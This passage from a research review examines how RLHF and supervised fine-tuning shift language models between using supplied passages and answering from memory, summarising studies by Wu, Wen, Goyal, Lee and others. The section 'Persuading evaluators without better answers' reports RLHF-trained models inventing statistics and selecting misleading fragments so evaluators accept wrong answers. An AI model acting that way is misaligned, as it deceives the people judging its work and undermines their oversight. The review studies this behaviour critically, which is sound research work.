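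Ouyang and colleagues also tested reading comprehension on SQuAD and DROP, two datasets of questions about supplied paragraphs, again unedited. RLHF models scored lower than GPT-3 on both, and mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning made the drop much smaller. The scores measure word overlap with a short reference answer, so wordier answers could explain part of the drop.

### Marking errors against the passages

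In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave a model ambiguous factual questions from the ASQA dataset, along with unedited passages containing the relevant information. The model wrote answers of several sentences, and people checked them against the passages.

They first fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 questions with human-written answers, then had it answer the remaining training questions. Workers read each answer and marked three kinds of error:

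- phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- facts that were wrong or that the workers could not verify from the passages
- information that the answer should have included but didn't

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The one for factual errors takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, and scores each sentence of the answer +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one. During reinforcement learning, the factual reward has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have weights of 0.3 each. Training also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

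For example, suppose a question asks how altitude affects boiling time, and the model writes that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes. The statement earns 0.3 for being relevant and loses 0.5 for being false, so the net reward is −0.2. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer a single number, without identifying which sentence was wrong.

For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary RLHF model. The same workers compared pairs of whole answers, considering every error they could find but not marking any.

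Human evaluators then checked answers to 200 test questions. Both RLHF models made fewer factual errors than the SFT model, and the fine-grained version made the fewest. The factual reward model gave the same ranking on the full test set of 948 questions:

| Training | Sentences with no factual error detected |
|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 human-written answers | 74.9% |
| SFT on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions | 75.6% |
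| SFT on 1,000 answers, then ordinary RLHF | 78.1% |
| SFT on 1,000 answers, then fine-grained RLHF | 81.6% |

The last figure probably overstates the fine-grained model's performance, since it was trained to get high scores from this same scorer. The human evaluators' judgments were not tied to the training reward in this way, so their agreement with the ranking is more informative. Training on nearly four times as many human-written answers made almost no difference to this score, as the second row shows.

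Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time, which gave the most useful result on context reliance. Without the factual reward, the share of sentences with no detected error on the development set fell to 64.0%, compared with 82.5% with all three rewards and 73.5% for the SFT model. The model tended to answer the question directly without referring to the passages, and it often hallucinated. Without the relevance reward, it copied large amounts of text from the passages, and its answers became about 76% longer.

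All these versions started from the same model and used feedback from the same workers on the same questions. Reinforcement learning made the answers either more or less faithful to the passages than supervised fine-tuning had, depending on which errors the reward penalised. Lowering the weight on the relevance reward from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of sentences without a detected error from 76.0% to 86.0%, probably because that reward discourages the model from including background from the passages.

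The factual reward model agreed with the workers on 77.8% of sentences, and it often made mistakes on sentences that heavily paraphrased a passage instead of copying it. The ordinary reward model predicted which of two answers workers preferred only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on such a weak signal still reduced factual errors, which is a little surprising.

### Persuading evaluators without better answers

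Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of less reliable rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their question-answering test used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. They did not edit the passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 531 examples, then continued training it with reinforcement learning, using one of two reward models. They trained the task-specific reward model on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two chatbots' responses.

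The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate the models' answers to 250 questions. Evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, but did not know which model had written the argument. They had three minutes to decide which option was correct, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong.

| Measure | Task-specific reward | General reward |
|---|---|---|
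| Answers that evaluators approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False-positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The models' correctness barely changed after RLHF. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators guessing at random would have accepted half of these answers, so those who judged the model trained with the task-specific reward did worse than guessing, even though they had the passage.

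Having the passage was evidently not enough for evaluators to catch wrong answers. They typically used all of their three minutes, which is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. Both models invented evidence, but evaluators found the RLHF model's inventions more convincing. The RLHF model sometimes made up statistics or selected fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. It was also less likely to switch from defending one option at the start to defending the other by the end, which had often exposed the earlier model's mistakes.

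### A missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code for Wen and colleagues' experiment and found that neither reward model received the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's response. The original paper's list of training inputs for the question-answering task doesn't mention a passage either. The reward models could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the passage, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF in general teaches models to argue well instead of reading.

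The language model itself was given only the beginning of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the questions could still be answered from these shortened passages, and it classified about 86–88% of them as having become unanswerable. When they reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The supplied pre-RLHF model already chose option B 88.5% of the time.

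They then repeated the general-reward experiment, giving full passages to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take longer prompts, and asked it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after it. In the original experiment, it had stayed at around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

The newer model and the step-by-step reasoning could have caused some of this improvement. To check, Chandna and colleagues kept both changes but removed the full passages again. Accuracy after training stayed close to chance, so access to the text clearly mattered a great deal. But they removed the passages from the language model and the reward model together, so the result doesn't show how much each model's access contributed.

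The critique is also limited, because the researchers didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the task-specific version, and a tight computing budget kept them from running more variations. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work also lacked the full passage. That is a reasonable defence of an experiment about imperfect feedback, but the design makes the experiment a poor guide to what happens when the feedback does take the passage into account.

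Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for choosing the correct option, which is closer to a verifiable reward than to human feedback. Correctness improved, and the evaluators' false-positive rate rose much less than with the learned rewards. This supports their view that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading arguments.

### What decides the direction

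| Experiment | Basis of the feedback | Could the reward model see the text? | Result compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of whole responses, with helpfulness first | Yes | More invented information |
| Wu and colleagues, ordinary RLHF | Comparisons of whole answers, based on all errors | Yes | Fewer factual errors |
| Wu and colleagues, fine-grained RLHF | Errors marked against the passages | Yes | Fewest factual errors |
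| Wen and colleagues | Judgements of arguments, or general chat preferences | No | Same correctness, more persuasive errors |

A reward model can check an answer against a passage only if the passage is in its input, but the first row suggests that this isn't enough. InstructGPT's reward model received the whole prompt, including any article the customer had supplied, yet it learned to predict rankings in which staying within the article was only one of several considerations. The feedback also has to penalise unsupported claims, and the people giving it need enough time to find them.

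The edited passage gives Australia's capital as Perth, so "Canberra" is an error under the rules Wu and colleagues gave their workers. If the factual reward model followed those rules, a sentence naming Canberra would earn 0.3 for relevance and lose 0.5 for the unsupported claim, while one naming Perth would earn 0.8. Without the factual reward, both would earn 0.3, so the model would get no extra reward for following the passage.

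It is less clear whether their reward model would follow the rules on an edited passage. It was trained on unedited passages, where a claim that the text supports is usually also true. A reward model that had learned to recognise false statements about the world could have done well on those examples, and it would penalise "Perth". The passages were part of its input, but the experiment doesn't show how much it relied on them when they conflicted with what it had already learned.

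InstructGPT's labellers could have favoured either answer, since "Canberra" is missing from the input and "Perth" is false. The final evaluation's instructions for borderline cases were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

A reward model like the ones in Wen and colleagues' experiment would give a response the same score with or without the edit, because the edit wouldn't be in the model's input. "Canberra" would probably score higher because it is the more plausible answer.

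The error rates in these experiments are also a poor measure of how often the models used their memory. If a model ignores an unedited passage and recalls the right answer, nobody marks an error. If it adds something the passage doesn't support, that counts as an error whether the model remembered it or invented it. A model could therefore lower its error rate by inventing less while relying on memory just as much. None of the three experiments used a known set, which would have helped to separate these cases.

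### Automated judges

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and these judges may have the same difficulty with edited passages. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), which is mainly about safety judgements, reviews earlier work and concludes that it is unclear how much judges use the information in their prompts. People who use these judges commonly assume that judges use this information. Instructions may not help much, since the review cites a 2025 finding that the best judges performed better without task instructions or a scoring rubric. However, it also cites a finding that some judges could adapt to a simple change in the task definition, though that work covered only four judges and one kind of change.

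A judge that already knows the right answer can agree with human raters about an ordinary document without reading it, so agreement alone doesn't show that the judge used the document. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares judges with people and considers a judge human-like if its score falls within one standard deviation of the human range. The study generated answers with and without documents, and when it supplied documents, its prompts told the model not to use outside knowledge. ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark that *SLMJury* (2026) cites, is specifically for judges working with supplied context.

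Edited passages would provide a more direct test. A researcher could give a judge or reward model a passage edited to name Perth as Australia's capital, compare its scores for "Perth" and "Canberra", and then repeat this with the original passage. If "Canberra" scored higher both times, training a model on those scores would push it towards answering from memory whenever its memory and the passage differed.

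## How context reliance rises and falls during supervised tuning

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models on edited passages every 50 steps during supervised fine-tuning. The models followed the passages more often early in training, then less often, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. For Llama 2 7B trained on the TULU dataset, the follow rate rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Testing only before and after training would have shown little change.

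### Models, training data and tests

The researchers trained three open base models on general instruction data: Llama 2 7B from Meta, Mistral 7B from Mistral AI, and Pythia 6.9B from the research group EleutherAI. TULU combines several existing instruction datasets, Alpaca consists of short instructions with responses written by an OpenAI model, and UltraChat consists of synthetic conversations. The researchers report results for six model-dataset pairings.

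Most runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern on TULU when the researchers trained all of its weights, which suggests the pattern is not an artefact of LoRA changing a model less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

The researchers tracked the model's general progress by its average score on four benchmarks: GSM8K (math word problems), MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) and SQuAD (reading comprehension). They used this average, not the effect on context reliance, to choose between two learning rates.

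They wrote three kinds of conflict test.

| Test | Example | Passage's answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World facts | A passage says that an earthquake in 2030 destroyed much of Kabul and the Afghan government moved the capital | Herat | Kabul |
| Biographies | A life story credits Enrico Fermi with painting the Mona Lisa | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| Quotes | The prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |

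At each check, Goyal and colleagues recorded how often the model followed the edited passage and how often it gave the remembered answer. They conclude that their models moved towards answering from memory.

The tests share some weaknesses with other edited passages. The Kabul passage still contains the word "Kabul", and another mentions Iraq's invasion of Kuwait before claiming that Iraq really invaded Qatar, so a model could copy the remembered answer from the text. The Fermi passage says Fermi was born in Vinci in 1452, which suggests Leonardo da Vinci. Because the earthquake in the Kabul passage happens in 2030, "Kabul" is arguably a correct answer to a question about the capital today, and a model that learned to read more carefully during training might give it more often.

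These weaknesses affect how high the follow rate is more than how it changes during tuning, because every version of a model was tested on the same items. They don't apply to the quotes, which have no passage to misread, but the quotes test something slightly different, which is whether an instruction can override a phrase the model has memorized. A fall on all three kinds of test is more convincing than a fall on any one.

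The early rise is easier to explain than the later fall. Training a model to do what the prompt asks should make it rely more on the context. Some of the rise may also come from the model learning to answer questions, since a base model can respond to such a prompt by continuing the passage or writing another question.

The trained models may have stopped treating the passage as authoritative. To test this, the researchers added the sentence "Answer the question based on the input context only" and tested Llama 2 7B again during its TULU training. The follow rate dropped in much the same way. In the 2026 results, by contrast, GPT-5.5 and other large models followed a false sentence nearly every time when told to use only the document. A 7-billion-parameter model partway through its first instruction tuning may just be bad at following such an instruction.

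### Explanations that the experiments count against

During fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 7B became more inclined to use its memory, even for facts that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Learning more about capitals from Alpaca could make a remembered capital harder to override, and Longpre and colleagues had found that T5 mostly fell back on answers from its fine-tuning data. To test this explanation, Goyal and colleagues removed the examples that name a country or its capital, about 5% of Alpaca, trained Llama 2 7B on the rest, and tested it on edited passages about capitals. The follow rate still rose and then fell.

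The follow rate still rose and then fell when the researchers trained only on the Alpaca examples that include an input text, which make up around 30% of the dataset. This run tested whether the fall could be due to too few passages in the data. Much of Alpaca asks for facts or advice with no supporting text, and a model that practises recall for most of its training could plausibly come to rely on it.

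They got the same result from SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. This is surprising, because SQuAD seems ideal for teaching a model to copy from a passage. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, do find that models trained with passages depend more on supplied text than models trained without them. But supplying a passage with every SQuAD example was not enough to prevent the fall.

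The timing of the fall in follow rate counts against another possible explanation, overfitting. A model that trains too long on the same examples can memorise them and get worse at everything else, so its benchmark scores should drop along with its follow rate, or before it. Goyal and colleagues report that the follow rate starts falling quite early in training, and that benchmark performance goes on improving long afterwards.

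This rules out a general decline in the model's abilities, but not every form of memorisation. None of the four benchmarks uses edited passages, and MMLU mostly tests recall. If the model increasingly relied on memory, its benchmark average could therefore rise while its follow rate fell.

### Examples that do not need their passage

The SQuAD result suggests looking at what each passage adds to what the model already knows. Suppose a training example supplies an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for. A model that already knows the response, "Argentina", can predict it without the overview. But if an example supplies a table of scores and asks for the five best players, the model needs the table because it can't know the scores in advance.

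Some examples fall in between, such as a request for the five top goalscorers of a named country. During training, the model predicts each token of the response from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. After the first player's name, it can work out the country from the response and recall the other four names, so it needs the passage for only a small part of the answer.

Goyal and colleagues call an example context-critical if the model needs the passage for the entire response. To find such examples, they hid the passage and measured the model's perplexity on the response, which is the exponential of the average −log p per token. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 0.01. A low perplexity means that the model barely needed the passage.

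Training on Alpaca without the 25% of examples that had the lowest perplexity raised the follow rate as before, but this time the rate barely fell afterwards. When SQuAD was filtered the same way, the rate did not fall at all.

This is the paper's strongest evidence for its proposed cause, since a modest change to the data removed most of the effect in two different datasets. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also reported a control that removes a random 25% of the data. Shrinking the dataset could itself reduce the effect, because a smaller dataset gives fewer updates per pass and a shorter run has less time to reach the falling part of the curve. The Alpaca run restricted to examples with passages partly addresses this objection, because it also used much less data and still showed the fall.

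The explanation also fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose models relied less on memory when more of their training questions came with passages containing the answer. In SQuAD the passage always contains the answer, so the model never needs to recall it, but recall still helps reduce the loss.

### Why the effect reverses

Goyal and colleagues propose that the follow rate rises before it falls because the balance between the two kinds of example changes during training. At first, the model does badly on examples that need the passage, and large errors produce large updates, so these examples dominate and the model learns to use the passage. As it improves on them, their updates shrink. The model can still lower its loss on the other examples by drawing on what it knows, so their updates begin to dominate and it learns to rely more on its memory.

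To make this precise, they analyse a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has just three tokens: an answer given by the passage, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The relation token divides its attention between the passage token and the subject token. Each of these supports certain answers, and the model adds up their support in proportion to the attention they receive. If w is the share of attention on the passage token, then

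score of an answer = w · (support from the passage) + (1 − w) · (support from the subject)

The support from the subject represents parametric memory. "Thailand" supports "Bangkok" because the model learned this association in pretraining. An unfamiliar subject supports every answer equally, so it doesn't help the model choose between them.

At the start w is 0.5. In their first result, the researchers freeze the support values and let training change only the attention. Leaving out a constant, each example then pushes attention towards the passage by

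w(1 − w) · (1 − p) · (support from the passage − support from the subject)

where both support values are for the correct answer and p is the model's probability of giving it. The last factor sets the direction of the push. If the passage supports the right answer more strongly than the subject does, attention moves towards the passage, and if the subject supports it more strongly, attention moves towards the subject. The factor 1 − p measures how wrong the model still is, so an example that it has nearly mastered has little influence.

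An invented example shows how the direction can change. Suppose a model is trained on two examples. In one, the passage names the mayor of a small town the model knows nothing about. In the other, the passage names Bangkok as Thailand's capital. Both passages give the right answer a support of 2. The subject gives it 0 in the mayor example and 6 in the Thailand example. All wrong answers together count as a single alternative with a score of 0. The last column applies the same attention to a passage that names Perth as Australia's capital. That passage gives "Perth" a support of 2, and "Australia" gives "Canberra" a support of 6.

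| Attention on the passage (w) | Push from the mayor example | Push from the Thailand example | Net push | Update rate on the Perth passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.134 | −0.018 | +0.116 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | +0.026 | −0.030 | −0.004 | 0.77 |

At the start, the model gives the mayor's name a probability of 0.73 and "Bangkok" a probability of 0.98. The mayor example leaves much more room for improvement, so training moves attention to the passage. If a large step takes w to 0.9, the mayor's name rises to 0.86 and "Bangkok" slips to 0.92, because the model now makes too little use of its stored knowledge about Thailand. The Thailand example then has the stronger effect on the next update, and attention starts to move back. These shifts also affect prompts about Australia, which neither training example mentions, because all of them use the same attention weights.

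Goyal and colleagues prove a general version of this. On average, the first training step pushes the model towards the passage, and the second pushes it towards the subject. The update rate, which they calculate from probabilities instead of counted answers, is higher after one step than before training or after two steps.

The proof shows that some learning rate produces the reversal, and it finds one by making the first step large enough to overshoot. This limits how much it explains, because real training takes many small steps. With small steps in the invented example, w would rise to about 0.87, where the two pushes cancel, and stay there. The update rate would level off at about 0.72 instead of falling. The theorem also assumes that examples that need the passage are at least as common as the others, which may not be true of real instruction data.

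Another of their results seems to explain a long decline better. When training can also change the support values, a single step makes the subject more predictive of the answer in examples that used to depend on their passage, so the model begins to memorise the mayor's name. If the town's support for the right answer rises from 0 to 1 in the invented example, the pushes cancel at a w of about 0.70 instead of 0.87, and the update rate on the Perth passage drops to about 0.4. Once the support reaches 2, the mayor example no longer pushes attention towards the passage. Goyal and colleagues prove the reversal and the memorisation separately, so combining them goes somewhat beyond what they show.

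Their remaining result about training is that adding examples with no passage, about facts the model already knows, increases the initial push towards the subject but doesn't change the push towards the passage. So plain recall questions should make the problem worse, even though removing them from Alpaca didn't eliminate it.

The predicted pattern also appeared in a real model. During training on Alpaca, attention on the passage, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell. The paper interprets this result cautiously because information from the passage spreads to other tokens as it moves through a deep network, so attention to the subject in a late layer may be carrying the passage's content.

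### Remedies and their costs

Removing the examples that are easiest to answer without the passage worked best at keeping the follow rate up, but the model trained on this smaller Alpaca set scored lower on the standard benchmarks than one trained on the full set. The method is also hard to apply to many instruction datasets, because measuring perplexity without the passage requires knowing which part of the prompt is the passage, and these datasets run the passage and the request together.

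Earlier, Longpre and colleagues had nearly eliminated T5's reliance on memory by adding edited passages to its training data, though they trained T5 only to answer questions and tested it on the same sort of swap. Goyal and colleagues added the same kind of name-swapped passage to general instruction data, in an amount equal to 10% of Alpaca. The follow rate improved notably on biographies but not at all on quotes. A biography with the wrong name in it closely resembles a swapped passage, unlike an instruction to end a proverb with the wrong word. The model therefore seems to have learned to handle one type of conflict without becoming more likely to follow the prompt in general.

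The added passages also reduced accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues say this is because SQuAD's passages agree with the truth, whereas the edited ones discourage true answers. That can't fully explain the drop if the model learned to follow passages, because every SQuAD answer is in its passage and copying it would still be correct. The drop suggests that the model learned something cruder, such as avoiding the answer it remembers. It may also have picked up habits from swapped text, which tends to be less coherent, or from the kinds of short answer that can be swapped. The paper doesn't break down the errors, so the cause is unclear.

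With TULU, the edited passages made up only 1% of the data. SQuAD accuracy didn't change significantly, but there was little benefit, and context reliance continued to decline. These two runs differ in both dataset and proportion, so they don't show what proportion would give the best trade-off.

The last remedy trains only the query and key matrices, which determine where an attention head looks. The researchers froze the value matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, because the theory attributes memorised answers to them. They also froze the feed-forward layers, where other work locates much of a model's factual recall. This raised the follow rate on world facts but not on biographies or quotes, and it could lower benchmark scores. If memorisation in the frozen weights were the main cause of the fall in context reliance, one would expect a broader improvement.

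Later work has tried training data that require closer use of the prompt. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to write long answers using only the claims it receives. The paper reports that this model stays well grounded in its context, and that preference optimisation strengthens the behaviour beyond what supervised fine-tuning achieves. This supports the view that the data are responsible, though it doesn't test the rise and fall. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) treats that explanation as established and adds counterfactual passages from ConFiQA to its training data to avoid the problem.

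### Related evidence from other models

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside a long irrelevant text and asked the model to retrieve it. Across eight models from five families, most instruct versions made more errors than their base versions. The model has no remembered answer that conflicts with the hidden sentence, so the test measures retrieval, not how the model chooses between two answers.

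The errors depended on the chat template, the set of markers that labels one part of the prompt as the user's and another as the assistant's. Llama 2 13B Chat recovered 92.1% of the keywords with the markers and 95.8% without them. Some instruct models did better than their base versions without the markers, so fine-tuning evidently hadn't destroyed their ability to find the sentence. With the markers in place, the attention heads that Wang and colleagues examined put less weight on the user's text, and artificially increasing that weight raised Llama 2 13B Chat's keyword recovery to 93.8%.

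Goyal and colleagues tested each model with the template of the dataset it was trained on, so the template might explain part of the later fall in the follow rate. Testing the same saved versions without the template's markers would show how much, but a plain prompt may also bring back the base model's tendency to continue the document, which would raise the follow rate for a different reason.

Wang and colleagues trace the bias to training examples whose responses make little use of the user's text. They scored each example by the amount of attention from its response to that text. With their chosen cut-off, 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT (a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT), 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as dependent on the context. The percentages vary a lot with the cut-off, from 11% to 22% for UltraChat, which Goyal and colleagues also used. Wang's group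 measured dependence by attention and Goyal's by perplexity, but both found plenty of examples that a model could largely answer without reading the user's text.

Wang and colleagues added a special token to the training examples that depended on the context, rather than removing those that didn't, and then added the same token to every test prompt. For Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, retrieval of the hidden sentence rose from 33.8% to 70.1% and SQuAD accuracy from 76.8% to 79.1%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of ten, fell from 6.49 to 5.74. This was the largest MT-Bench drop among the nine combinations of model and dataset, six of which improved. The method seems a gentler way to increase reliance on context than adding edited passages, but the researchers didn't test it on passages that contradicted the facts.

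Results from newer models give some support to the idea that training favours whichever source of the answer is easier to use. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the question's subject area. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents.

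Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that informative documents shifted the pressure to change from the feed-forward layers to the attention modules. This is roughly what the one-layer model would predict, since there is less need to store an answer that can be read from the document. In small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, however, the effect depended on the task. Adding worked examples to the prompt steadily increased reliance on them for bitwise and string operations, but didn't change it for arithmetic modulo 10. Models seem to come to rely on a useful context only when using it is simpler than learning the rule.

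Their results are compatible with the SQuAD experiment, where training with relevant passages eventually lowered the follow rate. Those researchers compare final models trained with useful documents to final models trained with useless ones, while Goyal and colleagues compare earlier and later versions of one model. A model trained on useful passages could lose some context reliance late in training and still end up with more of it than a model trained on useless ones.

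Attention can also shift from one part of a prompt to another. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tracks seven models, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, through 800 steps of supervised training on records of agents carrying out tasks. Attention to the task description declined overall, while attention to the agent's latest observation increased. The latest observation is often enough to predict the next action, so the model has little need for the task description. This closely parallels the case of a passage that a model can do without, except that the competing source is another part of the prompt rather than the model's weights.

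Wangsajaya and colleagues come closest to following up the original design. They test Llama 3.2 1B step by step during supervised fine-tuning and then during DPO, but they track its sensitivity to features of the passage, not its follow rate. Other studies compare only finished models. Pandere and colleagues, for instance, find that instruct models in three families follow terse false statements less often than their base versions, though *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* reports an exception in Qwen3-8B. None of these experiments measures the follow rate throughout supervised training on a newer model, so the evidence for the rise and fall still comes from three models released in 2023.

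## Supervised tuning with and without passages in the training data

The evidence for the rise and fall in context reliance comes from following one model through training on one dataset. Lee and colleagues instead tuned each of three base models twice on the same instructions, once with supporting passages and once without. The models trained with passages gave the edited passage's answer about 12 to 21 percentage points more often than those trained without.

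### One dataset in two versions

The training data came from Self-RAG, an earlier project that attached relevant text to individual sentences in the responses of existing instruction datasets. Lee and colleagues kept about 29,000 examples that had a relevant passage and trained on them with and without the passage. The instructions and target responses were the same in both cases.

The passage goes inside the response, directly before the sentence it supports. If the response says that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, a short text about Canberra comes right before that sentence. The loss excludes the passage's tokens, so the model learns to write the sentence given the passage but not to write the passage itself.

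The researchers trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for three epochs. They tested them on 11 question-answering datasets, supplying a passage with each question. One dataset is a conflict test built from Natural Questions, in which the expected answer is false and supported only by the passage.

| Base model | Conflict test, trained without passages | Conflict test, trained with passages | Average of all 11, without | Average of all 11, with |
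|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 66.5 |

The conflict score is close to a follow rate, since it counts responses that contain the passage's answer, including those that also give the remembered answer. Without a separate count of remembered answers, the update rate cannot be calculated.

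Some of the gain on the conflict test could come from better reading in general. Llama 2 also improved on SQuAD's unedited passages, from 42.9 to 58.3. But Llama 3.1 did slightly worse on ordinary Natural Questions after training with passages (46.2 compared with 48.0), and so did Qwen on SQuAD (60.5 compared with 62.7). Better reading therefore doesn't convincingly explain those two models' gains on the conflict test. Larger models trained with LoRA gained at least as much. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 79.5 on the conflict test compared with 60.5, and a 32-billion-parameter one scored 83.1 compared with 65.2.

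The layout of the prompt is a harder problem. According to *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, test passages take the same form as the training passages. The models tuned without passages were not trained on that layout, which could account for part of the gap.

Including passages in the training data was also not enough by itself. When the loss covered the passage as well as the response, Llama 3.1's conflict score was 47.0, well below the 60.7 of the model trained without passages. With the passage in the user's prompt instead, it was 33.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the passage has to store its contents, and so learns to answer from memory instead of reading the passage. The size of this effect is uncertain because an earlier version of the study reports 67.0 instead of 47.0, but both are below the 72.3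 reached when the loss skipped the passage.

### The cost when there is no passage

The models trained with passages did worse on factual questions when the test supplied no passage. But on seven general benchmarks, mostly of commonsense reasoning and science, Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4 after training with passages and 68.2 after training without them.

*Dancing in Chains* (2024) found a much larger drop in performance. Tuning Vicuna-7B on datasets whose answers depend on a supplied text made the model more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Shorter responses explained only part of the drop. The experiment changed the tasks and response style as well as the passages, whereas Lee and colleagues kept the responses the same, so the drop probably came mostly from the choice of tasks.

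Lee and colleagues trained four models, one for each combination of true or false facts with or without passages, to find out how passages affect what a model stores. For the false facts, GPT-4o generated a plausible wrong answer to each question and a passage of about 100 words that supported it without mentioning the true answer. A new GPT-4o session checked that the passage supported the wrong answer. For true-or-false questions, the researchers reversed the answer.

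Suppose the target response in a training example is "Perth". Without a passage, the model can learn to predict it only by changing what its weights store about Australia. If the example includes a passage that names Perth, the model can learn to copy the name instead, and the stored information can stay mostly unchanged.

The results fit this account. In tests without a passage, the model trained on false facts without passages had lost more of the true facts and learned more of the false ones than the model trained on them with passages. In tests with a passage, the models trained with passages scored higher, whether the passage was true or false.

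The test questions came from 1,000 of the training examples, so this experiment is about facts the models had just trained on. Its results complicate the suggestion in the earlier version of the study that training with passages makes a model gradually forget what it knows. The model trained without passages forgot more when the training facts were false. When the facts were true, that model may do better at recall partly because it has practised recalling them.

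### Attention and hidden states

Lee and colleagues also recorded which part of the text received the most attention for each response token when the two kinds of model answered Natural Questions. The passage received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the model trained with passages and 23.6% in the model trained without them. In the model trained without passages, the model's own earlier output received the most attention for 51.1% of tokens.

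They then compared each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, with and without a passage in the prompt. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, was 0.83 for the model trained without passages and 0.55 for the one trained with them. Adding a passage therefore changed the second model's hidden states more.

Both measurements are consistent with greater context reliance, but neither shows that the model took its answer from the passage, because the passages were unedited. The difference in similarity could also reflect the layout, because removing the passage gives the model trained with passages an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Suppressing particular attention heads, as Pandere and colleagues did, would be a better test of cause.

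### Mixing the data or routing between models

Many applications need a model that can both use a passage and answer without one. Lee and colleagues first tried mixing training examples with and without passages, keeping the total number fixed and including passages in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Increasing the share with passages generally raised scores on tests with a passage and slightly lowered scores on tests without one. An even split gave the best balance.

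They then tried keeping two separate models. A simple rule sends a question to the model trained with passages if the prompt contains one, and to the other model if it doesn't.

| System (Llama 3.1 8B) | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| One model, mixed data | 55.6 | 53.0 |
| Two models with routing | 56.7 | 54.5 |

The scores are averages over nine datasets, covering tests with and without passages. With LoRA, the model trained only with passages scored 52.9, so mixing added almost nothing to the average. The researchers recommend routing, although it gains only 1.1 to 1.5 points and requires a second model or a second set of LoRA weights.

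The comparison leaves out the conflict test because a model can't be expected to give the false answer without the passage that contains it, so it doesn't show whether mixing makes a model rely less on edited passages. The routing rule also doesn't depend on what the passage is about. If a search for the capital of Australia returns a page about Canadian rivers, the rule sends the question to the model most likely to rely on that page.

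Lee and colleagues found some sign of this problem. The advantage of training with passages shrank as they increased the number of retrieved passages to 20. They suspect that irrelevant passages misled the model.

### Knowing when to ignore the passage

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, proposed that a model should rely first on a relevant passage, then on its memory, and last on an irrelevant passage. They count a passage as relevant only if it implies an answer to the question, so being on the same topic is not enough.

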